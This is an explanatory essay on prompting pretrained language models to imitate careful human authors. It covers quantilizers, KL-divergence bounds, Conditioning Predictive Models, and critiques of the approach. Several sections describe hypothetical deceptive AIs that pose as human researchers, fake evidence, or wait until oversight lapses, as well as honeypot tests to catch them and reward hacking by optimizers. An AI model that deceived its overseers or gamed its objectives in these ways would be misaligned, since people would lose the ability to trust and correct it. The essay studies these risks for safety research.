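# Prompting a pretrained language model to act as a careful human would

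## How a text predictor could stand in for a careful person

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one by gathering an enormous body of writing (web pages, books, forum threads, computer code) and cutting it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They then adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the token that comes next. A model with only this training is called a pretrained predictor, or base model. Developers train some base models further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. These are called instruction-tuned models, and they include the chat assistants most people know.

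A pretrained language model only continues documents. Given the first half of a recipe, it produces a plausible second half. To generate text, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Some AI safety researchers think this process could be used to imitate a careful person. If the text so far (the prompt) reads like the work of someone cautious and competent, the probable continuations should be ones that such a person would write. A user could then ask for a plan and get roughly the one that person would have written. It is harder to say whether a prompt can do this reliably enough for important uses.

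### The author behind the text

Predicting the next word well takes some guess about who is writing. "The patient should take" goes on one way in a hospital guideline and quite another way in an advertisement for supplements. The training text seldom comes with a description of its author, so the guess has to come from the words themselves. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write this down as a mixture. Let c be the text so far, u the passage that comes next, and z the author's hidden traits and state: beliefs, goals, mood and so on. Then

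p(u|c) = ∫ p(u|c,z) p(z|c) dz

The model's probability of continuing c with u is a weighted average over the kinds of author z who might have written c. Each author's probability of going on to write u is weighted by p(z|c), the probability of that author given c. These weights are the author distribution. Sampling from the model is then equivalent to picking an author from p(z|c) and letting that author write the next passage.

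The prompt appears in both factors. In p(u|c,z) it sets the subject, since even a known author writes differently about tax law than about gardening. In p(z|c) it is evidence about who is writing, and this second role is the one that matters for getting the model to write as a careful person would. A user's prompt changes the probabilities of the possible authors, not the model itself.

A small example with toy numbers. Suppose only two kinds of people write notes on server maintenance. Careful authors write 20% of the notes and hasty authors 80%. The prompt contains one revealing sentence: "I haven't tested this on the old machines, so treat the estimate as provisional." Say a careful author would put such a sentence at that spot one time in 20, and a hasty author one time in 500. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, multiplies each prior by the matching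 likelihood and rescales:

p(careful | sentence) = (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.002) = 0.01 / 0.0116 ≈ 0.86

One sentence has raised the probability that the author is careful from 20% to 86%, which also changes the predicted text. If careful authors recommend a backup before deleting anything 90% of the time, and hasty ones 20% of the time, the probability of backup advice rises from 34% to 80%. The sentence has this effect because a careful author is 25 times as likely to write it as a hasty one. A sentence that both would write equally often doesn't change these probabilities, however prudent it sounds. Even after the shift, about one continuation in seven still comes from the hasty author.

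The word "careful" also describes many different people. Kang and colleagues point out that this is true of any short list of traits, so two runs of the same prompt can produce two people who differ in everything the prompt left open. They don't count this as a model error, but it is a nuisance for anyone who wants to simulate one particular person. It matters less here because any careful person will do, as long as everyone the model might simulate from the prompt really is careful.

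How close does training bring a model to the true mixture? The usual yardstick is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

KL(P‖Q) is the average, over cases drawn from P, of the logarithm of the case's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. It is zero when the two distributions match. The order of P and Q matters. Suppose a tenth of the documents in the training data are rants, and a model gives rants zero probability while keeping everything else in proportion. Then KL(data‖model) is infinite, because the data contain documents that have zero probability under the model. KL(model‖data) is only 0.15 bits, because everything the model writes is nearly as probable under the data.

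Next-token training minimizes KL(data‖model), as Kang and colleagues note, so it penalizes a model for leaving people out. With enough representative data, and training run to completion, the model's distribution approaches that of the people who wrote the corpus, which includes careful people along with everyone else who writes on the internet. On Kang and colleagues' account, instruction tuning then gives the model one consistent voice, so the personality part of z hardly responds to the prompt any more. The proposal to summon a careful author by prompting therefore applies mainly to pretrained predictors.

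Referring to "the author" is a simplification. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, think it implausible that a capable model simulates one writer at a time, since what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings. They treat the model as a predictor of a whole world seen through a "camera", the process that collects and filters text from the internet. Prompting then means fixing an observation and asking what else is probable given it, including what happened earlier. If somebody finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very likely there yesterday. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect a network to carry out this inference literally. Likewise, the mixture formula describes the probabilities a good predictor should end up with and leaves open how the network computes them. The formula can accommodate their wider picture if z includes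 the author's circumstances as well as character. But a user can condition only on observations, such as a page on which somebody claims to be careful, and can condition on the person actually being careful only through observations that imply it.

### Quantilizers

A predicted careful person would be useful for ordinary careful work. The more ambitious use comes from an older worry about optimization. An agent that picks whichever action scores highest on a stated goal will exploit anything the goal leaves out. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed a remedy in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, an AAAI-16 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives Taylor's example of a system that is told to win money on the stock market and pursues that goal without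 regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer takes three inputs: a score U(a) for each action a, a fraction q, and a base distribution D(a), which gives the probability of each action under some way of behaving that people already trust. It ranks all actions from best score to worst and adds up their base probabilities from the top until the total reaches q. It then draws at random from this shortlist, in the proportions that D gives. With q = 0.1, the agent takes a random action from the best tenth of what the base would do. With q = 1 it imitates the base, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer.

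The guarantee follows almost at once. The shortlisted actions have base probabilities that add up to q, and the quantilizer's probabilities have to add up to 1, so each one gets divided by q:

Q(a) = D(a)/q on the shortlist, and Q(a) = 0 off it

An action that straddles the cutoff gets only the remaining probability, which is less than D(a)/q. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, which means that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Carey (2019) proves this as a lemma in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If a careful person would take some disastrous action once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most once in ten thousand.

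Notice that nobody had to say which action was disastrous. Take any cost c(a) that is never negative, multiply both sides of the inequality by it and sum over the actions:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

The expected cost of a quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of the base, for every such cost function, including those its designers never thought of. MIRI gives this limit as 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. Quantilizing is also the best an agent can do under that restriction. If no action a may have a probability above D(a)/q, the agent scores highest by giving the best actions the maximum probability allowed and the others none.

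Keeping KL divergence from the base small is a weaker requirement than quantilizing and doesn't give the same protection. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 sits log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, from its base, measured as KL(Q‖D). Suppose an agent takes a disastrous action, which the base takes one time in a million, a tenth of the time and otherwise copies the base exactly. Its divergence is only about 1.5 bits, but it has made the disaster 100,000 times as likely. KL is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare action becomes much more likely. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a forum post that places quantilizers in a family of compromises between imitating and maximizing, draws the same distinction. It notes that other members of the family, unlike quantilizers, can give some actions much higher probability than the base does.

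Carey splits true performance into the stated score and a hidden part that the designers care about but failed to write down. The bound on total performance holds when there is a limit to how good the hidden part can be. Without that limit, ordinary actions might carry large hidden harms and benefits that cancel out on average, making the base look safe. The shortlist might then keep the harms and drop the benefits. Repeated choices also weaken the bound. Two separate choices, each quantilized at 0.01, can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely as under the base, because the two factors of 100 multiply. For text, the 1/q bound therefore covers a whole plan only if whole plans are ranked. Ranking sentence by sentence would quickly make the bound too weak to be useful.

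Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores, using recorded human play as the base. In one, a hopping robot was scored on leaning forward when the real aim was to move forward and stay up. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaws on all three tasks and did badly by the true measure, and the quantilizers beat it every time. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping robot, but quantilizing did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including video pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. So most of the benefit over ordinary reinforcement learning came simply from staying close to the human players.

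### Where the base distribution comes from

The guarantee is only as strong as the base distribution is safe, because it limits only how many times more likely a terrible action can become. If the base does something terrible once in a hundred times, a multiplier of 100 permits it every time. *Another view of quantilizers*, a forum post, describes a quantilizer as treating its stated goal as an estimate of the true one that is accurate on average across the base distribution, while assuming that the errors fall where they do the most harm. On this view, if the base changes, there is no longer any reason to trust the goal.

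A careful human policy is the set of probabilities with which a cautious, competent person would take each action. It is an attractive base for a quantilizer because such people seldom do anything catastrophic in ordinary work. Strategies that would look bizarre to them get very little probability, even if nobody has thought to forbid them. MIRI gives the example of a system that tries to lower cancer rates by giving people some other fatal disease first. A person working on cancer would essentially never do that, so a quantilizer built on that person's behavior would hardly ever do it either. In a research agenda for machine learning safety, Taylor et al. (2016) give a related reason to target human behavior. If a system correctly did "what a trusted human would have done" after some thought, the outcome should be no worse than if that person had the system's abilities.

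The base distribution has to be competent as well as cautious. Taylor et al. say the main problem with quantilizers is the difficulty of finding a distribution whose top 1% will probably solve the task while a random draw from the whole is still safe. The Rényi post gives an example where the first requirement fails. An AI that can solve Sudoku, though not in the way a person does, learns to imitate how people fill in the grid. Its imitation rarely produces a correct solution, so a quantilizer built on it rarely does either, unless q is tiny.

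Nobody can write such a distribution down. Carey could record people playing a video game, and the hopping robot took around four hours of play. For a task like "plan this research project", the actions are all the documents a person might write, and the policy would need a probability for each. In 2016, Taylor et al. were unsure that imitation would ever work for tasks like designing a new jet engine, since it might require a detailed psychological model of the person imitated.

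A pretrained predictor has learned from a vast number of human documents and already assigns a probability to every document, so it is an obvious choice for the base. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a 2022 forum post, proposes prompting such a model with a statement that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish the task and is about to describe how. Each continuation is then a draw from the base. Drawing a hundred and keeping the best-scoring one gives a rough quantilizer with q = 0.01. A version of the cap still applies, because a plan can be chosen only if it is among the hundred, and the chance of that is at most a hundred times its chance in a single draw.

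Safety then depends on the distribution of authors that remains after the prompt. In the maintenance notes example, one good sentence left 14% of the weight on hasty authors. Suppose careful authors take some disastrous step once in a million times and hasty ones once in a thousand. The mixture takes it about once in 7,200 times, and quantilizing at 0.01 can raise that to once in 72. With careful authors alone, the limit was once in ten thousand. A commenter on the 2022 post likewise expected an unsafe base distribution to matter more than the safety lost through filtering. According to the post itself, the prompt might draw someone who isn't so good but believes otherwise. That person's text would still fit the prompt.

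## The view that careful conditioning can safely obtain human-level work

Hubinger and colleagues make the fullest case that a well-chosen prompt can limit a model to predicting safe authors. They propose building a model that only predicts, then conditioning it so that the predicted text comes from people doing useful work and never from another AI system. They think this is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from large language models, though they spend most of their paper on ways it could fail. Their running example is research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want, which they chose because it seems to contain the hard parts of any ambitious request.

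Hubinger and colleagues insist on human authors because they expect text by people, even quite unusual people, to be fairly safe, while text by a future AI with goals of its own might not be. A model that tries to predict such an AI is dangerous even if the model is no smarter than a person. They compare it to a human researcher who does their best to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should take. They also object to the common practice of having a language model continue a dialogue after the label "AI:", since this asks the model to predict what an AI would write.

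Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model trained to copy trusted people has no clear way to become better than they are. A predictor might exceed them, because it can predict people who have never existed but plausibly could. A modest example is a version of a real researcher who always slept well and was always in a good mood. A researcher's best days are much better than their worst, so a long run of best days would already be valuable.

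### Likely outcomes and optimal ones

Much of this view developed in forum posts in 2022. In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, Jozdien (2022) contrasts an optimizer with a predictor by imagining that each is asked for a lot of paperclips. The optimizer picks the outcome with the most paperclips, and in the standard cautionary tale it turns everything within reach into paperclips. The predictor returns the most likely situation that involves a lot of paperclips, which is someone buying them at a store.

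Human behavior is an attractive base for a quantilizer for much the same reason. But favoring likely explanations protects the user only when the request has an ordinary one. If no ordinary events would produce what the prompt describes, the most likely remaining explanation may be very odd.

Jozdien wanted to simulate an alignment researcher, and ultimately a superhuman one. Jozdien expected the training text to already contain the information that makes up such a person, so the task would be to extract it. Jozdien would settle for having weaker models critique proposals or expand drafts into full posts. A commenter asked whether prompts that look equally sensible to the user would produce roughly the same advice or radically different advice. Jozdien replied, based on limited experience with GPT-3, that larger models seem to depend less on phrasing.

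*Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers a prompt in which "Alice" introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher and then answers questions. If Alice does well on a set of test problems, she may be what she claims to be, but she may also be an overconfident person who happened to succeed, or an AI with other goals that is playing along until it no longer has to.

To make the overconfident Alice less likely, Jermyn opens the prompt with 132 theorems and Alice's proofs, which a muddled person could hardly have written. Because the user has to supply the proofs, this can't establish that Alice is much better than the best humans. A stronger version states that she has solved 47 open problems, and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers confirmed the solutions. But the user hasn't seen these proofs, and an AI that had fooled the checkers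 would fit the description equally well. Jermyn would therefore start the interview by asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them.

Jermyn suggests exposing a deceptive Alice with honeypots, prompts that describe a world where a hostile AI would gain by revealing itself. In one, a desperate country has promised its military hardware to any superhuman AI that helps destroy its enemy. Jermyn admits that an AI patient enough to steer events gently over a million years would pass this test.

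Another of Jermyn's prompts leaves out Alice and describes a more careful civilization. In the year 2000, humanity bans research that would make machine learning more capable, restricts chips with more than 10,000 transistors, and starts spending 2% of GDP on alignment. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook on how to align superhuman AI, with proofs, and others check it for another century. The prompt ends where the contents of the textbook should begin. A user could sample several textbooks from slightly different histories and compare them. Jermyn says the approach depends heavily on the assumption that the model stays accurate however far the prompt departs from reality. A commenter worried that the most likely cause of such a strange history might be an AI that had already taken over.

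### Prompts as observations

Jermyn's prompts include a list of "observations", and Hubinger and colleagues build their analysis around the idea of observations. A prompt specifies only what reaches the model's "camera", the process that turns events in the world into training text.

They illustrate the difficulty with an example from earlier work, a diamond in a vault filmed by a security camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a suitable screen in front of the lens, the footage doesn't change. A user who conditions on footage of a diamond therefore gets some worlds with a diamond in the vault and some with a screen in front of the camera. Likewise, a page with the words "a careful engineer wrote this plan" may come from a careless engineer, or from someone trying to sell something.

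What a model infers from an observation also depends on what it has already learned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine conditioning a model on Evan Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that has learned little about Hubinger might infer a return home to family. A model that has learned more, including that Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area, might infer that there was an earthquake. The two models would then make very different predictions from the same prompt, and a user who had thought of only one explanation could easily miss the other.

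### The ARC report demonstration

Hubinger and colleagues tried a small version of their idea on GPT-3.5, then a recent OpenAI model. They prompted it with the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and took the most probable token at each step. The continuation began "Unfortunately, there is no single solution" and went on to discuss what one might involve. They remark that this is a sensible prediction, because a document with that title probably wouldn't contain a solution. They then put "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the same title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. This time the model generated an introduction saying that the report presented a full solution and outlining what it would cover.

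The label clearly changed the kind of document the model predicted, but it is much less clear that it improved the research. The continuation promises principles and strategies without stating any. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model predicted an article that claims to solve alignment, and that they can't tell whether it was the model's best attempt. They printed their first try with each prompt, which rules out cherry-picking, but the comparison covers only two short texts.

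This GPT-3.5 model was instruction-tuned, whereas the plan is about pretrained predictors. When they tried the original base model, davinci, the bare title again produced text that offered no solution, and adding the ARC label didn't seem to help. So the demonstration is some evidence that a label could steer an instruction-tuned model of that period, but the little evidence they report for a pretrained predictor suggests that a label doesn't help. They had also used a future date in place of the ARC label in an earlier example, which they dropped when further tests left them unsure that the date had any effect.

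### Making the observation more specific

A single label in a prompt can have many explanations. For example, a page titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be a real textbook or an April Fools' joke. Hubinger and colleagues would rule out the joke by adding observations to the prompt, such as the page as it appeared on several days other than April 1, technical reviews from other sources, reports in reliable newspapers, and cryptographically signed statements from alignment researchers vouching for the contents. They expect this to be enough to deal with jokes and fiction in the long run.

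Each addition also makes the whole scene less likely to occur. Eventually the best explanation is that somebody wrote it as a prompt. The model might then continue the prompt with more endorsements and never get to the textbook. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a user could hide the artifice, because some facts are far easier to check than to invent. For example, a computer can easily multiply two proposed factors of a 600-digit number to check them, but finding the factors is enormously harder. They hope instead for a model that can recognize a prompt and still predict what would follow if the scene were real. They also expect AI companies to work on this for commercial reasons, since a model that only lengthens its prompts is of little use.

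Metadata would give the user more control over the conditioning. If developers attached the true date and web address to every training document, a user could condition on a page that actually comes from the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, instead of only mentioning the forum in the prompt. If the tags appeared at random points in the training text, a user could also stop partway through a continuation and check the probabilities the model assigns to different dates and sites, which would directly reveal part of the author distribution.

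A tag is still only an observation, and someone can fake it or get it wrong. Hubinger and colleagues want developers to commit, as visibly as possible, to training only on genuine tags. They argue that a false tag in a user's prompt should do no harm if the training data never contained false tags.

Hubinger and colleagues are interested in future dates because a page from 2050 might contain research that nobody could write today. But a model trained only on existing text may assume that a present-day writer made up the future date. They gave another GPT-3.5 model excerpts from newspaper articles under various dates and asked whether they were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it accepted with earlier dates. But the results were erratic. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in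 New York in July. The researchers weakly believe that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. They remain undecided about whether it is better to predict the future or an altered present, because the future may contain both more advanced research and more dangerous AI systems.

### Keeping other AI systems out of the prediction

Dates and endorsements do little to distinguish a human author from an AI that writes like one, which Hubinger and colleagues treat as one of the main dangers. In one of their samples, GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article under the heading "The future of AI" that ended with the sentence "This article was written by an AI writer." This model, too, was instruction-tuned, which may have biased it toward such a line. But Hubinger and colleagues expected AI text to increase on the internet, making any given page more likely to have an AI author.

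One remedy is to train only on older text, from a time when powerful AI systems were unlikely to exist. The model then has less to learn from, and users can make fewer useful requests. Developers could instead train on everything and let users condition on an invented past, but a model with data up to 2022 has plenty of evidence that there was no nuclear war in 2020, so a prompt that describes one may look like fiction or forgery. Hubinger and colleagues also consider filtering AI-written documents out of newer data. The filter would have to be close to perfect, because any AI text that slips through is evidence to the model that the text it predicts can be AI-written. Even a perfect filter wouldn't remove text that a powerful AI had gotten humans to write.

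A prompt can also describe a world where advanced AI is less likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a breakdown in international supply chains, a steep rise in the price of computing, or a catastrophic solar flare. Their most extreme suggestion is a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to keep working for a long time. The scenario doesn't have to be desirable, because people in the real world only need the answer that the predicted researchers find.

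The method has two limits. First, it depends on the probability the model assigns to the disaster, and a model with a better grasp of international politics might give nuclear war a much lower probability than its user would. Second, the model will assign some probability to the possibility that a powerful AI already exists and can fake whatever the prompt describes, and no story about the future can push the risk below that level.

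Short time spans also reduce the risk, since they leave less time for somebody to build a dangerous AI. A user could make up for the lost time by running many separate requests in parallel, but only if the project can be divided into parts. Feeding one answer into the next request raises the risk again, because a year of research that appears overnight is an even stranger observation than the same research done over a year.

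The risk also accumulates over many requests. If each request has an independent probability p of producing a prediction of a deceptive AI, a user can expect one after about 1/p requests. If p is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one in a thousand requests is 63%. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the risks may not be independent. The model's data may already determine whether such AIs are likely, even though the user doesn't know. In that case, either all the answers are predictions of a deceptive AI or none are, and further requests add no risk beyond that of the first.

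### Asking for less

The simplest precaution is to request no better work than the model can produce. A more ambitious request gains the user nothing but still raises the probability that the predicted author is an AI. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want users to stay on what they call the capability elicitation frontier, where the user requests the best work the model can do and no better. To find it, a user writes a series of prompts describing better and better work, each prompt less likely than the one before, then runs them in order and stops when the measured quality of the answers no longer improves. By this standard, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" was a poor prompt for GPT-3.5, which could not produce one.

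This search has to go at least one step past the frontier to find it. The search also depends on someone being able to grade the answers, which is hard for alignment research.

Decision transformers offer finer control. They are trained to predict the score of a piece of work before the work itself, so a user can choose a score and sample work to match. Hubinger and colleagues liken this use to a quantilizer, and the mathematics is similar. If a fraction r of the base distribution would earn the chosen score, conditioning on that score multiplies the probability of each matching action by 1/r, just as a quantilizer multiplies by 1/q. A good but unremarkable score has a fairly large r, so conditioning on it preserves most of the protection the base distribution provides. But a careless user can just as easily ask for a score far above any in the training data, and Hubinger and colleagues warn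 that this makes decision transformers more dangerous if misused.

All these techniques have the same ceiling. Hubinger and colleagues suppose that conditioning without them becomes unsafe as soon as a request exceeds what a median human would do, but that with them it might stay safe up to the limit of what any conceivable group of humans could do. They picture that group as highly capable people working under perfect conditions for perhaps five years. They concede that the approach fails beyond that point, because asking for something no human society could produce practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI. They offer conditioning as a temporary solution, hoping that the first models able to transform the world will still be below the ceiling and that people can use them to help align the next ones.

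Even below the ceiling, a model predicting a person works the way that person would. When a model solves a problem in written steps, the best way for it to split the problem up may be one that no human would choose. Hubinger and colleagues call this a serious problem for anyone who insists on human authors while competitors don't. Competitors are also a danger in themselves, because training a large predictor is expensive but trying an unwise prompt costs almost nothing for anyone with access to one. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a development team member who, out of curiosity, uses the model to look up their own future great-grandchildren.

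### Why prediction might be an easy goal to instil

The argument so far assumes that the model really is a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model has some other long-term goal and predicts well during training only because that serves the goal. The usual argument for expecting this is that training tends to find simple solutions, and a goal such as "satisfy human preferences" is complicated. Even a model with a perfect picture of the world would need a lot of extra information to pick out what human preferences are. A simple selfish goal plus the ability to work out what the trainers want might require less information.

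Hubinger and colleagues think this argument is much weaker when the goal is prediction. Predicting text is hard nearly entirely because it requires modeling the world, which a deceptive model has to do as well. The goal "output what comes next" adds almost no information to that world model, so a deceptive goal has little or no advantage in simplicity. Next-token training also doesn't directly reward long-term planning, and it makes knowledge of a model's own situation less useful than training in which the model acts in the world does. Jacob Pfau questioned this last point in a comment on the forum version of the argument, saying that as developers filter their data more strictly, a model gains more from knowing how they do it. Hubinger agreed that such knowledge helps with prediction, but still expected it to matter less than in most other kinds of training.

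The simplicity argument has its own gap, because a predictor also needs a rule for which camera it is predicting. The simplest rule may be to consider every possible source of the data, including a simulation run by a future AI that wants to influence the model's predictions. Conditioning can't exclude this source, because anything the user puts in a prompt could also appear in the simulation. Hubinger and colleagues want a model that predicts only physical cameras, and they think that real confidence that a model does this will probably require tools for inspecting its internal workings.

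### The programme since 2023

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic, considers the argument about pretraining largely vindicated, because models have grown a great deal and pretraining still produces predictors rather than agents. Hubinger put the chance that pretraining alone would lead to catastrophic misalignment at 5–10% in early 2024 and at 1–5% by late 2025. These estimates concern the kind of model pretraining produces, and the essay offers no new evidence on whether careful prompts can get safe and useful research out of it.

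Hubinger also stands by an older warning that a more capable model can portray more capable characters. A weak model predicts a superintelligent AI poorly, so further training favors a character drawn from science fiction instead. With a stronger model, training may start to favor the superintelligent character, which could be much better at hiding bad intentions. Hubinger's research recommendations include interpretability, better oversight, and training a robustly good character, but not conditioning a predictor on human authors.

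Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, list the 2023 paper by Hubinger and colleagues among their predecessors and keep its account of prompting. They describe how developers could turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant by showing it sample conversations (fourteen in one case) in which an assistant behaves helpfully, so that a helpful reply becomes the most likely continuation. On their view, further training then refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, and the model learns early on that this character is an AI. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to keep AI characters out of the prediction as far as possible, whereas Marks and colleagues would rather give the model better AI characters to learn from, by adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data.

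## The view that a prediction of a careful person is not a safe substitute for one

Hubinger and colleagues expect careful conditioning to fail once a request exceeds what any group of humans could do. Other researchers expect problems much earlier, as soon as somebody optimizes over a model's predictions. A model predicting a careful person gives a small probability to actions that person would never take, because of uncertainty about who is writing and how they would act in a new situation. This hardly matters to a user who draws one sample, but an optimizer searches for whatever scores best, and that may be one of these unlikely actions.

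### Trading safety for power

Jermyn, who devised the Alice prompts, concluded in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that quantilizing a prompted model has little advantage over using the model directly. A single answer to a prompt like "You are a good person who wants to accomplish [task]" is about as useful as a random good person's work. Jermyn points out that such a person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

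A user who wants better work can add "extremely capable" to the description. This makes top human performance possible, but it also raises the odds of a bad outcome. Jermyn gives the example of a biologist whose very beneficial invention happens to make engineered pandemics more likely, which is a risk with anything that makes people more capable.

Alternatively, the user can draw many answers and keep the best one. That answer might come from the same biologist on the best day of their life, from a more capable biologist who is unlikely to exist, or from a deceptive AI posing as a good human biologist. Both methods gain power by moving away from the ordinary human work that made the base distribution trustworthy.

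Sampling also takes a lot of compute for the power it adds. Keeping the best of 1/q samples gives about log₂(1/q) bits of selection, where each bit halves the share of answers that qualify. Each further bit therefore takes twice as many samples. A hundred samples give about 6.6 bits, a thousand give 10 and a million give 20. Jermyn thought a developer would probably do better to train a bigger model for longer.

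One commenter replied that Jermyn should have compared quantilizers with other optimizers, not with the predictor itself. Quantilizers were meant to be safer than other optimizers when the base distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. The commenter also suggested training a second model on the filtered answers to avoid the computation that repeated sampling requires. The reply is a fair defense of quantilizers, but their safety still depends entirely on the prediction of the careful person.

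Another commenter proposed asking only for the research of a pretty good biologist and feeding the answers back into training, so that the research the model produces for "pretty good" would improve over time. Jermyn agreed that this might avoid a sudden switch from human-like authors to AI-like ones, but found it quite plausible that a continuous path leads from the median human to a very dangerous model.

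A further reply noted that the quantilizer guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit. Carey puts the limit on hidden benefits instead and derives a formula. Suppose the base distribution's average hidden loss is at most k, and no action has a hidden benefit greater than c. Then a quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most

k/q + c(1 − q)/q

With q = 0.01, the bound is 100k + 99c. A rare action can cause an extremely large loss without breaking this bound, as long as the base's average loss stays small. If c has no limit, only exact imitation (q = 1) keeps any guarantee. Jermyn doubted that hidden losses have a useful limit.

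Carey had raised a more basic objection in a short note, *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021). Prompting a model is already a kind of quantilizing, with q equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. Conditioning on a text of probability p can make a continuation up to 1/p times as likely as before. If each word of a 20-word prompt had one chance in ten, p would be 10⁻²⁰, and a cap of 10²⁰ on the increase rules out practically nothing. So even if the training text is mostly harmless, a user can't conclude from this that the prompted model is safe, and the prompted distribution itself has to be trustworthy.

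### What a few careless authors do to the bound

In the maintenance notes example, one good sentence left 14% of the weight on hasty authors. Suppose a much better prompt leaves only 1% on careless ones, with the same rates of serious harm as before: once in a million actions for careful authors and once in a thousand for careless ones. The risk from one sample is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

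or about once in 91,000 actions. Quantilizing at 0.01 can raise that to about 1 in 900, still eleven times the limit of 1 in 10,000 for careful authors alone.

The careless 1% account for about 91% of the risk because they cause harm a thousand times as often as the careful authors. The careful authors would become the main source of risk only if the careless share fell below roughly 0.1%. A user who reads a few dozen samples cannot tell a share of 1% from a share of 0.1%.

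The score can make this worse, because careless plans may well score better, for instance by skipping slow precautions that the score doesn't reward. With q = 0.01, the shortlist could consist entirely of work by the careless 1%, even though the other 99% of plans came from a careful person.

### Close to the prediction, far from the person

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an optimizer could exploit the prediction even if every author in the record were trustworthy, with no careless 1% to amplify.

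Cohen and colleagues study reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can. Developers often add a penalty or a limit on the agent's KL divergence from a base model to stop it from drifting into strange behavior. Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models used this method. That is no longer quite true, since *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent models trained without the penalty.

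Cohen and colleagues assume that trusted humans took all of the first k actions. "Trusted" means only that these people can be relied on to avoid the bad outcomes in question. A Bayesian predictor, which weights every hypothesis by how well it explains the record, then forecasts what those humans would do next. An agent pursues its reward while staying within some KL divergence of that forecast.

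Training a predictor B on the actions of a trusted person T keeps KL(T‖B) small, and the limit on the agent A keeps KL(A‖B) small. The user wants KL(A‖T) to be small, but this isn't guaranteed, because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, can be large between two distributions that are both close to a third.

For example, suppose the careful person T never disables a certain alarm, and the predictor B gives that action a probability of 1%. KL(T‖B) is only about 0.014 bits, so B is an excellent predictor by this measure. An agent A that copies B exactly has KL(A‖B) = 0, but KL(A‖T) is infinite, because A sometimes does what T never does. Even if A disables the alarm every time, KL(A‖B) is only 6.6 bits. Next-token training penalizes a predictor for giving too little probability to things the person does, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to something the person never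 does.

Measuring closeness differently doesn't necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues also consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. If this distance is limited, only actions that maximize the reward become more likely, even if the base is a perfect copy of the trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least guarantees that whatever is impossible under the base stays impossible, but very little is impossible under a Bayesian predictor.

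### Little constraint in new situations

The main theorem concerns moments when something happens for the first time. Let E be an event that has never occurred in the agent's history and has just occurred. Let U be the score the agent pursues, and v any target below the highest expected score available. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest computer program that specifies x, so that simple things have a small K. Then some policy A has an expected score above v and satisfies, in bits,

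KL(A‖B) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·B(h))

Here B(h) is the probability the predictor gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. For an agent that just adds up its rewards, K(U) is tiny. The last term is there because the proof involves a search for a policy, and the search needs a stopping condition. Adjusting the target v can keep that term small, but may lower the score.

The proof uses an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction, which covers every computable hypothesis about how the humans act. A hypothesis whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Every hypothesis has a twin that predicts the same actions until E happens and score-maximizing actions from then on. The twin's program needs only Δ extra bits of code to recognize E and search for a high-scoring policy, so the twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.

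Before E happens, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. When E happens, the twins together still hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and they all predict that the humans will start maximizing the score. An agent that does exactly this therefore has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits from the predictor. If Δ is 30, the predictor gives the switch a probability of at least about one in a billion, and a KL limit of 30 bits allows it.

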